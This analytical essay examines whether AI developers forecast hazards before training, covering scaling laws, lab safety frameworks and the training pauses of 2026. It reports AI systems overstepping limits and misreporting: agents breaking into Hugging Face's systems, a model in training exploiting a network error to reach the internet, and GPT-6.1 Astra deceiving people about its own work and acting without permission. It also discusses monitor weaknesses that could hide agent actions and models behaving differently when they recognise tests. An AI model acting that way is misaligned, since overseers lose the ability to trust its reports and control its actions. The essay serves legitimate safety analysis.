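A forecast made before training has also proved correct for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), researchers fitted a scaling law to networks two to four levels deep and predicted that a deeper network trained on 250,000 examples would memorise nothing. They trained four such networks and found no memorised samples among those they checked.

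Like forecasts of average test scores, these laws benefit because errors on individual items partly cancel out. They help a developer decide how much data a model needs. But someone whose address is in the training text wants to know whether a model will memorise that address, and an average can hide higher rates of memorisation for passages that appear many times in the data.

The difficulty of forecasting which passages a model will memorise fits the epistemic explanation, since a developer can lose a whole model to a leak. However, Biderman and colleagues tested only whether models trained with less compute memorised the same passages. They did not test whether features of the text, such as its wording or subject, could improve the forecast, so their results don't show how much better a well-funded attempt would do.

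### Skills that have not appeared yet

The 2023 policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that researchers might discover scaling laws for dangerous capabilities, which would let developers predict these capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and compute. Developers could then avoid training models with certain dangerous skills. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method is a step in this direction, but they tested it only on harmless tasks.

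Many evaluators instead look for a precursor, an easier skill they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. Suppose a developer tests a series of models, each trained with four times the compute of the last. If the dangerous skill needs ten times as much compute as its precursor, at least one model will have the precursor but not the dangerous skill, which gives the developer a warning. If the dangerous skill needs only twice as much, the chance of a warning is about one half. If both skills appear at the same level of compute, there is no warning.

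*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that some third ability might produce both the precursor and the dangerous skill at once. Better algorithms or post-training could also bring a dangerous skill without more training compute, so a developer that schedules its tests by compute could miss it. The precursor approach needs no more resources than ordinary testing, but it depends on the precursor appearing first, and according to *Declare and Justify* (2024), there are no good methods for establishing that one capability will arise before another.

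### Predicting uplift from test scores

A model's skill is also only part of the danger. What matters for misuse is uplift, or how much the model improves a person's ability to cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as

U = performance with AI / performance without AI.

People in the comparison group can still use ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with it.

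Measuring uplift properly can take months, by which time a developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past studies to fit a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

The β coefficients would show how strongly each test score relates to uplift. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new study with people only for spot checks or when the estimate was high. This would cost little once the formula was fitted, but they have not fitted it.

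There is very little data to fit the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, but only five report a ratio and only one has public data. The most comparable results are Anthropic's ratios for a virus-reconstruction task, which were 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio rises with each model, but a formula with three coefficients could fit three numbers exactly with almost any set of tests, so a perfect fit would not show that the formula works.

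The measurements are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) reported a ratio of 2.1 on a task about planning the acquisition of biological weapons. Anthropic's next study of that task gave the same model a ratio of 1.5, which was not statistically significant. If two studies of one model differ this much, a forecaster needs many studies to see a trend.

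The formula has two further problems. It requires the new model's test scores, which do not exist until the model is trained. A developer who wanted to use it before training would have to forecast those scores too, adding the errors in those forecasts to the formula's own. The ratio also becomes infinite if people cannot do the task at all without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a special warning, since the model has made someone newly capable of harm, but a regression cannot be fitted to an infinite value.

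### Traits hidden in the training data

Developers can check training data for harmful content, but a model can also pick up traits from text that looks harmless. Researchers have found, for example, that training on sequences of numbers can give a model a preference for a particular animal. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before finetuning.

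They ran the candidate training examples through the original model and recorded its internal values at the end of each. They averaged these values, multiplied the average by a chosen strength, and added the result to the model's internal values while it answered test questions. If the model began to favour pandas, they predicted that training on the data would have the same effect. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each item as its favourite. For each item, the researchers used training data from which they had removed any apparent reference to it.

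| Item | Before finetuning | Predicted | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method did better than keyword searches or asking GPT-4o to examine the data, which both found nothing. It predicted the right direction for three items, but predicted only a small rise for Reagan when the actual rise was very large. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Ordinary training data caused nearly the same fall, so the method missed an effect of finetuning that had little to do with the hidden trait.

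The predictions of unsafe answers were also rough. The original model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of the test prompts. Wang and colleagues predicted that finetuning on one harmless-looking dataset would raise this to 52.1%, but the true figure was 44.85%.

Even the good predictions are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added values and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which strength to choose. The datasets also contained only examples with the trait, whereas a real dataset would mix them with many others.

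The method took about 20% of the computing time of finetuning, but the finetuning runs in the comparison lasted at most two hours on a single chip. At that scale, a developer could train the model and test it instead. The saving would matter more for a very large run, but nobody has tried the method on one.

### Whether labs use these forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) provides the best evidence that forecasts of harmful behaviour work for commercial models. The researchers estimated how often new models would misbehave by testing them on a sample of real user traffic from before each release. They then compared these estimates with what happened after GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were released. They made the estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome.

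Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some types of misbehaviour are much more common than others, so the correlation could be this high even if some estimates were far off. The method was more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one in 8 of the 11 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

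This forecast needs a finished model and real user conversations, which developers have but outside researchers usually lack. It covers behaviour common enough to appear in a sample of traffic, so it complements the Gumbel method, which forecasts rarer failures.

Anthropic's own researchers developed the Gumbel method, so the company had a motive and the means to use it. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's public summary, presents the method as a way for developers to act on rare risks before release, but does not state that Anthropic has used it for a release. The studies of memorisation and hidden traits do not report any use by a large developer either. Anthropic's system cards report uplift measured on finished models, while Vaccaro and colleagues' formula for predicting uplift remains a proposal.

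Labs may still use these methods. A developer could keep a forecast internal, or report it in a system card that the research papers do not mention. Finding out how many developers report such forecasts would require a systematic search of recent system cards, which the studies described here did not do.

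## Forecasting duties and the training pauses of 2026

Developers have more reason to forecast hazards if failing to foresee one has consequences for them. Two changes have made those consequences more serious. First, developers made public promises about dangerous capabilities, and the European Union imposed duties on them. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training after their models misbehaved. If the incentive explanation is right, these changes should lead to more and better forecasts.

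### OpenAI's promise to forecast risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set rules for handling catastrophic risk, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because better security takes time to build, OpenAI promised to research "scaling trends for dangerous capabilities" and prepare in advance. Earlier that year, it had announced a plan to register capability predictions before training.

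Under these rules, a forecast alone could require OpenAI to act. The company promised tighter security if a model reached the high level, or if it forecast that one would. For the critical level, it promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model got there. In its hypothetical example, staff discover a better way of prompting a model, and their updated scaling estimates put the next model at the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops training it until safeguards bring the risk back down to high. The example was stricter than the rule, which allowed training to continue if the safeguards would be ready in time.

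OpenAI did not explain how it would make such a forecast. The framework contains no formula, no margin of error and no way of scoring earlier forecasts, and its sample scorecard lists only current risks. *Declare and Justify* quotes what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Financial Times in the same year: "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us."

The framework did commit OpenAI to repeating its evaluations whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as extra computation, more than doubled. Frequent tests can give a warning without an explicit forecast, but only if an easier precursor skill appears far enough ahead of the dangerous one. Nobody knows the size of that gap in advance, so a developer that relies on this schedule is implicitly forecasting that the gap will be large enough.

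*Declare and Justify* lists what a sound forecast of a future model's dangers would require. Evaluators have to think of every route to harm, choose the right warning signs, track everything that could raise capabilities, and turn these into accurate predictions. They could earn trust with a record of successful forecasts, but in 2024 no such record existed. Building one would also be slow, because a company that released one major model a year and forecast its level in each of four areas would have only four results to check annually.

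In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four levels with two. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* summarises both duties as applying to models that have reached a threshold, whereas the 2023 wording also covered models that OpenAI expected to reach one. The difference may be small in practice, since in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model when it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

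The 2025 version reserves these duties for risks that OpenAI considers measurable, among other criteria. It puts other hazards, including long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for research. The epistemic explanation accounts for this division, since a company cannot enforce a threshold it cannot measure. But the division also weakens the incentive to learn how to measure these hazards. A hazard that nobody can measure triggers none of these duties, so a developer that invents a good test for it creates extra work for itself.

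### Thresholds at Anthropic and dates in the EU Code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked in a similar way. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares a dozen developers' policies and quotes the two main concepts in Anthropic's, "Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards". Most of the policies define similar thresholds and compare them with test results, which can show whether a model has crossed a threshold but not when a future model will.

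Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would also have to write an affirmative case, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The case would identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, a hazard discovered late could halt a valuable model, so the company had good reason to invest in early warnings. It had less reason to do so under the new policy whenever a rival was close behind.

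The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, comes closer to requiring a real forecast. Signatories divide risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any of their existing ones. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

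A forecast of this kind might give a 30% chance that a developer will have such a model by June 2027 and a 70% chance by June 2028. Over many forecasts, outsiders could check whether events the developer rated 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. A promise to test every new model can't be checked this way, because the developer can keep it without predicting anything. A forecast that the next tier will arrive sometime between 2026 and 2040 will probably be right, but it is too vague for anyone to plan around.

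In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework describes risk assessments for models already released and, in some cases, for models in internal use that might get around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also promised to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The six-month deadline is for a review and does not predict when a hazard will arrive.

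MIRI, a research institute that focuses on extreme risks from AI, raises a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that any list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete, because advanced AI may produce outcomes that nobody could have expected. A developer could correctly predict when each risk on its list will arise and still miss the one that causes a disaster. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if it exceeds the benefits. But that estimate would have to include some allowance for unlisted hazards, and MIRI's own argument implies that this allowance would be very uncertain.

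### What OpenAI has forecast in public

OpenAI made one public hazard forecast in December 2025, when it warned that its upcoming models would probably reach the High level in cybersecurity, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. The warning was a real prediction because it concerned unreleased models and could have turned out wrong.

About nine months later, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, if suitably equipped, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI was right in December to warn that capability was rising, but it did not publish a probability for each level, so outsiders cannot tell whether it expected Critical capability so soon.

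OpenAI had first raised the possibility on 7 August 2026, when it wrote that Astra's performance in preliminary evaluations was strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This was a cautious reading of tests on an existing model. It gave the company a few weeks' notice, compared with the six months in its 2023 example.

| Statement by OpenAI | Subject | What outsiders could check later |
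|---|---|---|
| Six-month warning in the 2023 framework | An imaginary model | Nothing, since it was an example |
| Warning of High cyber capability, December 2025 | Upcoming models | Whether a model reached the level, but not whether it arrived on time |
| Promise to reconsider model reports every six months, May 2026 | Existing models | Whether the reviews took place |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical capability, August 2026 | Astra, already under test | Whether further tests confirmed it |

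None of these statements gives a date or a numerical probability for a hazard in a model that OpenAI had yet to train.

### Training stops and starts

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

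OpenAI reported a different problem in the same month. It had let some employees use a model trained for very long tasks, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It also turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests behaved more safely in real use, but it could write the tests only after seeing the failures.

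The warning about Astra led to further restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold.

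OpenAI held the largest run because it first wanted to carry out "smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behavior", test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Labs use small runs in much the same way to predict loss, but OpenAI turned to them for evidence about harmful behaviour once the large run looked risky enough. It did not publish a predicted rate of misbehaviour for the large run, so outsiders cannot compare a forecast with the outcome. The small runs may have served mainly to find faults in the safeguards.

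Anthropic also interrupted some of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halting external cyber evaluations. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with. Anthropic paused this training even though it had dropped its general pledge to pause six months earlier.

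OpenAI's next interruption began on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts the resulting pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models at 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident shows that a developer needs to predict weaknesses in its own systems as well as the model's attempts to exploit them. It does not show that the small runs in August had misled OpenAI, because a forecast of a model's behaviour cannot reveal every mistake in a network.

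In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in that pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the interview.

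OpenAI found these problems by testing the model after it had paid for the training. A forecast that each version would be at least as well aligned as the last would have been wrong. The company hoped to reuse the same base model for new RL runs, which would preserve its much larger investment in pretraining. Altman described the decision as normal and argued that the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore a failed product as well as a hazard, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to avoid such models.

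These interruptions were expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. A reliable hazard forecast could save some of this money. If a developer could show that half of its work was safe enough for light monitoring that added 2%, the average overhead would fall from 20% to 11%. Developers now have a financial reason to want hazard forecasts, much as the cost of large runs gave them a reason to want scaling laws.

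### What OpenAI wants developers to show before a run continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal document as a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard.

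*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case more narrowly, as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI moved the argument earlier, to when the model is still being trained.

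The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in detail. They cover three types of safeguard:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should remove flawed tasks from the training data and penalise models that exploit loopholes, so that RL does not reward cheating. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
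- **Containment:** Developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments, using partly trained versions of the models they are training, and close any gaps they find.
- **Monitoring:** Developers should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it does damage. They should store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.

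The guidelines apply only to RL and do not cover using the model inside the company or releasing it. OpenAI presented them as a first version and invited comments.

### Whether a safety case is a prediction

A developer that argues for continuing a training run is predicting that the next stage will be acceptably safe. Anthropic wrote in its sketches of safety cases that the conclusion would ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. A limit of one in 10,000, for example, would be a probabilistic forecast, though a very difficult one to check. OpenAI's guidelines, as published in September, mostly describe precautions and do not require a number.

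Precautions can reduce the need for prediction but not remove it entirely. If a model has no way to reach the internet, it matters less whether it will try. But suppose a model will carry out 10 million tasks with tools during a run and will try to break a security rule in one task in a million, while monitors catch 99% of attempts. It will make about 10 attempts, and there is a 10% chance that the monitors will miss at least one. If RL makes the model ten times as likely to try, it will make about 100 attempts, and the chance of a miss rises to 63%. The developer cannot tell whether the monitoring is good enough without estimating how training will change the model.

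The 99% is also uncertain. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. A safety case that used the original detection rate without accounting for such a weakness would have been too optimistic.

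Tests with partly trained models also require extrapolation, because a model that fails to escape its test environment halfway through training may succeed once training is finished. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of an RL run to forecast the pass rate on maths problems in the second half, but they had a smooth curve to extend. If no version of a model has escaped so far, the developer has only escape rates of zero to extrapolate from. The developer could instead measure how far each version gets towards escaping, but it would have to show that this measure rises predictably.

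OpenAI has suggested blocking a model if it recognises tests too often. This resembles using attention logits to warn that a training run will fail. Wortsman and colleagues learned which logits were dangerous by letting many small models fail. A limit on test recognition may be sensible, but to validate it as a forecast, a developer would need evidence that models above the limit are more likely to behave badly when nobody is testing them.

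In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relied heavily on isolation and security during training because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. These reviews are closer to forecasts than tests after release are, but they cannot inform the decision to train a model because the model already exists by then.

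Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that such behaviour does not appear under demanding tests, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims concern what models have done or what monitors could detect now. They would be useful evidence for forecasting the next model's behaviour, but someone would still have to make that forecast.

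### Why OpenAI changed its approach

The timing fits the incentive explanation. In 2023 OpenAI promised to forecast catastrophic risks, but it delayed its largest RL run to get evidence from smaller ones only after an incident had harmed another company. Eleven weeks after the incident, it proposed safety cases for training. OpenAI itself lost training time to the pauses, which also set back its release schedule. If the company could have obtained the same evidence earlier, its failure to do so looks like a matter of priorities.

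Altman gave a different reason for the August slowdown in an interview quoted by thezvi, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The Hugging Face incident also showed OpenAI that its monitoring was too narrow. Before the summer, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier RL runs, but not every evaluation or training run with tools. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, likewise concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks were now emerging during development.

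In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit came too late to explain the August pause, but OpenAI may have expected legal trouble as soon as the July incident became public.

Observers disagree about why OpenAI brought in outside assessors. ITPro writes that political pressure forced it to, and points to a voluntary agreement that OpenAI had signed at the White House. Thezvi writes that nobody was forcing the company to do anything, but criticises it for giving the assessors less access than Altman had promised in September. Both accounts are compatible with the agreement, which created an expectation but not a legal requirement.

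Publicity seems to have had less influence on OpenAI's handling of its long-running model. By 20 July OpenAI had paused the model, built tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. This probably took longer than the few days since Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI seems to have started the work because it had discovered something new about the model, which supports the epistemic explanation. It also had a commercial reason to make the repairs, because it wanted to use the model.

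OpenAI spent most of the extra money and time on isolation, monitoring and faster ways to stop a model. According to IT之家, the company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A company losing weeks of training would have had good reason to use accurate forecasts more if they had been available at a reasonable price, so OpenAI's choices suggest that it had no forecasting method it trusted enough to replace these defences.

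This evidence is limited, because even a developer with good forecasts would want strong defences, and engineers can strengthen a network much faster than researchers can develop and test a new prediction method. In a first-person essay published by OpenAI, the writer recalls that the company saw consistent returns from scaling around 2017 and so sought far more compute. OpenAI has had nearly a decade to turn that observation into plans for larger models, but by November 2026 only four months had passed since the Hugging Face incident. That is too little time to show whether stronger incentives would produce equally useful forecasts of hazards.

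## Incentive problem or knowledge problem: the cases compared

The record of forecasts since 2020 is much longer than the record since the Hugging Face incident. Some forecasts saved developers large sums, while others would mainly have protected other people. Some of the predicted quantities were also far easier to measure than others. Comparing the cases on both points tests the incentive and knowledge explanations.

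### What each explanation predicts

If either explanation is right, we should expect good forecasts of loss, which is easy to measure and useful for the developer to predict. We should also expect poor forecasts of a hazard that nobody can measure and that the developer gains little from predicting. Cases like these do not help us choose between the explanations, however many there are.

Hazards that are easy to measure but unprofitable to predict are more informative. Labs will neglect these hazards if incentives decide what they forecast, but if knowledge decides, they will forecast them about as well as anything else that is equally easy to measure. Profitable quantities that are hard to predict are also informative. Labs will try to forecast these and often fail if knowledge is the obstacle, but they should succeed if incentives are the obstacle, because profit gives them a reason to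 make the effort.

The table gives a judgment of each case on these points. "Partly" means the developer would gain from a good forecast, but other people would bear much of the harm from a bad one. The last column covers only public forecasts.

| Forecast | Does it pay the developer? | Can researchers measure the quantity cheaply beforehand? | Have developers made the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
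| Best split between model size and data | Yes | Yes | Yes, but wrongly from 2020 to 2022 |
| Best learning rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, accurately by OpenAI's account |
| Scores on individual tests | Yes | Only once small models beat chance | Yes, with mixed results |
| Failed training runs | Yes | For some causes | Sometimes, but failures still surprise them |
| Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) | Yes | Yes, early in the same run | Yes, from 2025 |
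| Over-optimisation | Yes | Only with an artificial measure of quality | Yes, in 2022 |
| Onset of reward hacking | Partly | Yes, for known loopholes | In research, in 2026 |
| Which passages a model memorises | Partly | Yes, but small models miss many | No reported use by a large developer |
| Traits hidden in training data | Partly | Not reliably | No reported use by a large developer |
| Common misbehaviour after release | Partly | Yes, with a finished model and user traffic | Yes, for GPT-5.4 |
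| Rare harmful answers | Partly | Yes, with a finished model | In research, with no reported use for a release |
| Help with building weapons | Little | No, it takes studies with people | No |
| When a dangerous skill will arrive | Little | No agreed method | One warning, with no date or probability |

Developers have attempted every forecast that clearly benefits them, and have published almost nothing on the two hazards they would gain little from forecasting. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, and so does the knowledge explanation, because nobody can measure those two hazards in advance with modest resources.

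Labs cannot predict everything they would profit from predicting, and these failures fit a knowledge problem better than an incentive problem. Scores on individual tests remain erratic, and Nvidia lost part of a very large training run to a divergence it never explained.

The table contains no hazard that is clearly both easy to measure and unprofitable, the kind that would best reveal neglect. The nearest cases conflict. Anthropic's researchers developed a way to forecast rare harmful answers even though much of the benefit would go to others, which counts against neglect. But forecasts of reward hacking needed little compute and still appeared only in 2026, which suggests neglect.

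### The case for incentives

The developer keeps all the money that a good loss forecast saves, but much of the harm from a bad hazard forecast falls on others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a loss forecasting method costs $10 million to develop and saves the developer $50 million, a tenth of the compute in a $500 million training run. Suppose another $10 million would buy a hazard forecast that removes a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected benefit is $100 million, but if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, its share of that benefit is $5 million. A company that counts only its own costs will pay for the loss forecast but not the hazard forecast, although the hazard forecast is worth twice as much to society.

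The people who bear the other 95% may never have used the product, and they may live under a different government from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems can cause harm outside the country where a company built them.

A discouraging performance forecast can also save a developer money. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues tested how well language models of different sizes could predict people's film ratings. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, while the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match that system, so a developer would know not to try. A forecast that a model will be dangerous can also lead a developer not to build it, but the developer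 then gives up a product it could have sold.

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, argue that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a developer can compare the cost of a model with its likely value in advance. They list five uses for the laws:

- finding the lowest loss a budget can buy
- judging whether a larger model might do things that smaller ones cannot
- checking whether a new technique still helps at scale
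- finding bugs in training
- comparing models of different sizes

All five help a developer build better models. Judging what a larger model might do could also help forecast hazards, but the paper recommends it for forecasting progress and tackling more ambitious problems.

Incentives can be too weak even when everyone knows how to make a model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot, cost the firms money. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

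c = a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. The harm therefore follows a power law with a floor, as loss does, and nobody in the model is ignorant of it.

The supplier may still invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates with the firms recover only part of what safety saves them. Suppose extra safety data costs the supplier $6 million and saves its customers $10 million. If bargaining gives the supplier half of the saving, it gets back $5 million and does not buy the data. Bystanders, unlike these customers, cannot bargain with the supplier. Tsoy's analysis covers fairly minor errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, for which nobody has shown that harm follows such a simple curve.

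The incentive argument is stronger the more of the damage developers escape. In the example of the $10 billion accident, the hazard forecast pays for itself once the developer bears 10% of the damage. OpenAI's lost weeks of training and its 20% monitoring overhead suggest that developers' share is rising, at least for hazards that appear while the model is still inside the company.

### The case for missing knowledge

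Loss is unusually easy to predict because it is an average over millions of tokens, developers can measure it in even the smallest model, and they can check their forecasts immediately. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. A single skill is a tiny part of what a model does, so it can change abruptly while the average loss changes smoothly.

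Their example is GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. A forecaster who had only the smallest models would have had almost no trend to extend. If the skill had been dangerous, the developer might have discovered it only after paying for the largest model.

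A hazard can also escape notice because nobody thinks to test for it, which leaves developers with no measurements to fit a scaling law to. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, though they believe nobody should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring system. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had intended the models to acquire either the skill or the bias.

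How people use a model also matters. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. Developers look for such problems by red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results depend on who the testers are, their instructions, the number of rounds of attacks and the tools the model can use. Finding no problems therefore does not show that the risk is low.

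Holden Karnofsky adds reasons that apply to more capable systems. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he contrasts AI with cars, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real one. Tests of AI safety may be much less informative because of four problems:

- **Lance Armstrong:** A model that behaves better in tests may have become more honest or better at hiding its behaviour, as the cyclist hid his doping.
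- **King Lear:** A model may behave well while people can still correct it and change once it has power over them. Nobody can safely run that test.
- **Lab mice:** Present models may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so studying them is like studying human medicine only in mice.
- **First contact:** Systems far more capable than people may behave in ways that nobody can imagine beforehand.

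The lab-mice problem has eased since Karnofsky wrote the essay. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was deceptive about its own work, so researchers now have real deception to study. The Lance Armstrong problem has become more urgent, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

If models can recognise tests, a forecast of their misbehaviour can be wrong even when the curve fits the data perfectly. Suppose three generations of a model each misbehave in 4% of real tasks, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first generation recognises none of the tests, the second half and the third three quarters, the measured rates will be 4%, 2% and 1%. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 0.5% for the next generation, while the true rate may still be 4%. Loss is much harder to distort,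 because a model can get a low loss on new text only by predicting it well.

These difficulties do not apply to every hazard. Karnofsky accepts that testing for toxic language is fairly straightforward, and Ganguli and colleagues found that toxicity rose smoothly with model size. The trend has exceptions, as Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla but about equally toxic. Still, missing knowledge is a much weaker excuse for failing to forecast toxicity than for failing to forecast deception.

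### How measurable work displaces other work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why people may neglect valuable work that is hard to measure. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to test results may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking. They may do this even if they think curiosity is important, because time spent on it reduces the bonus they can expect.

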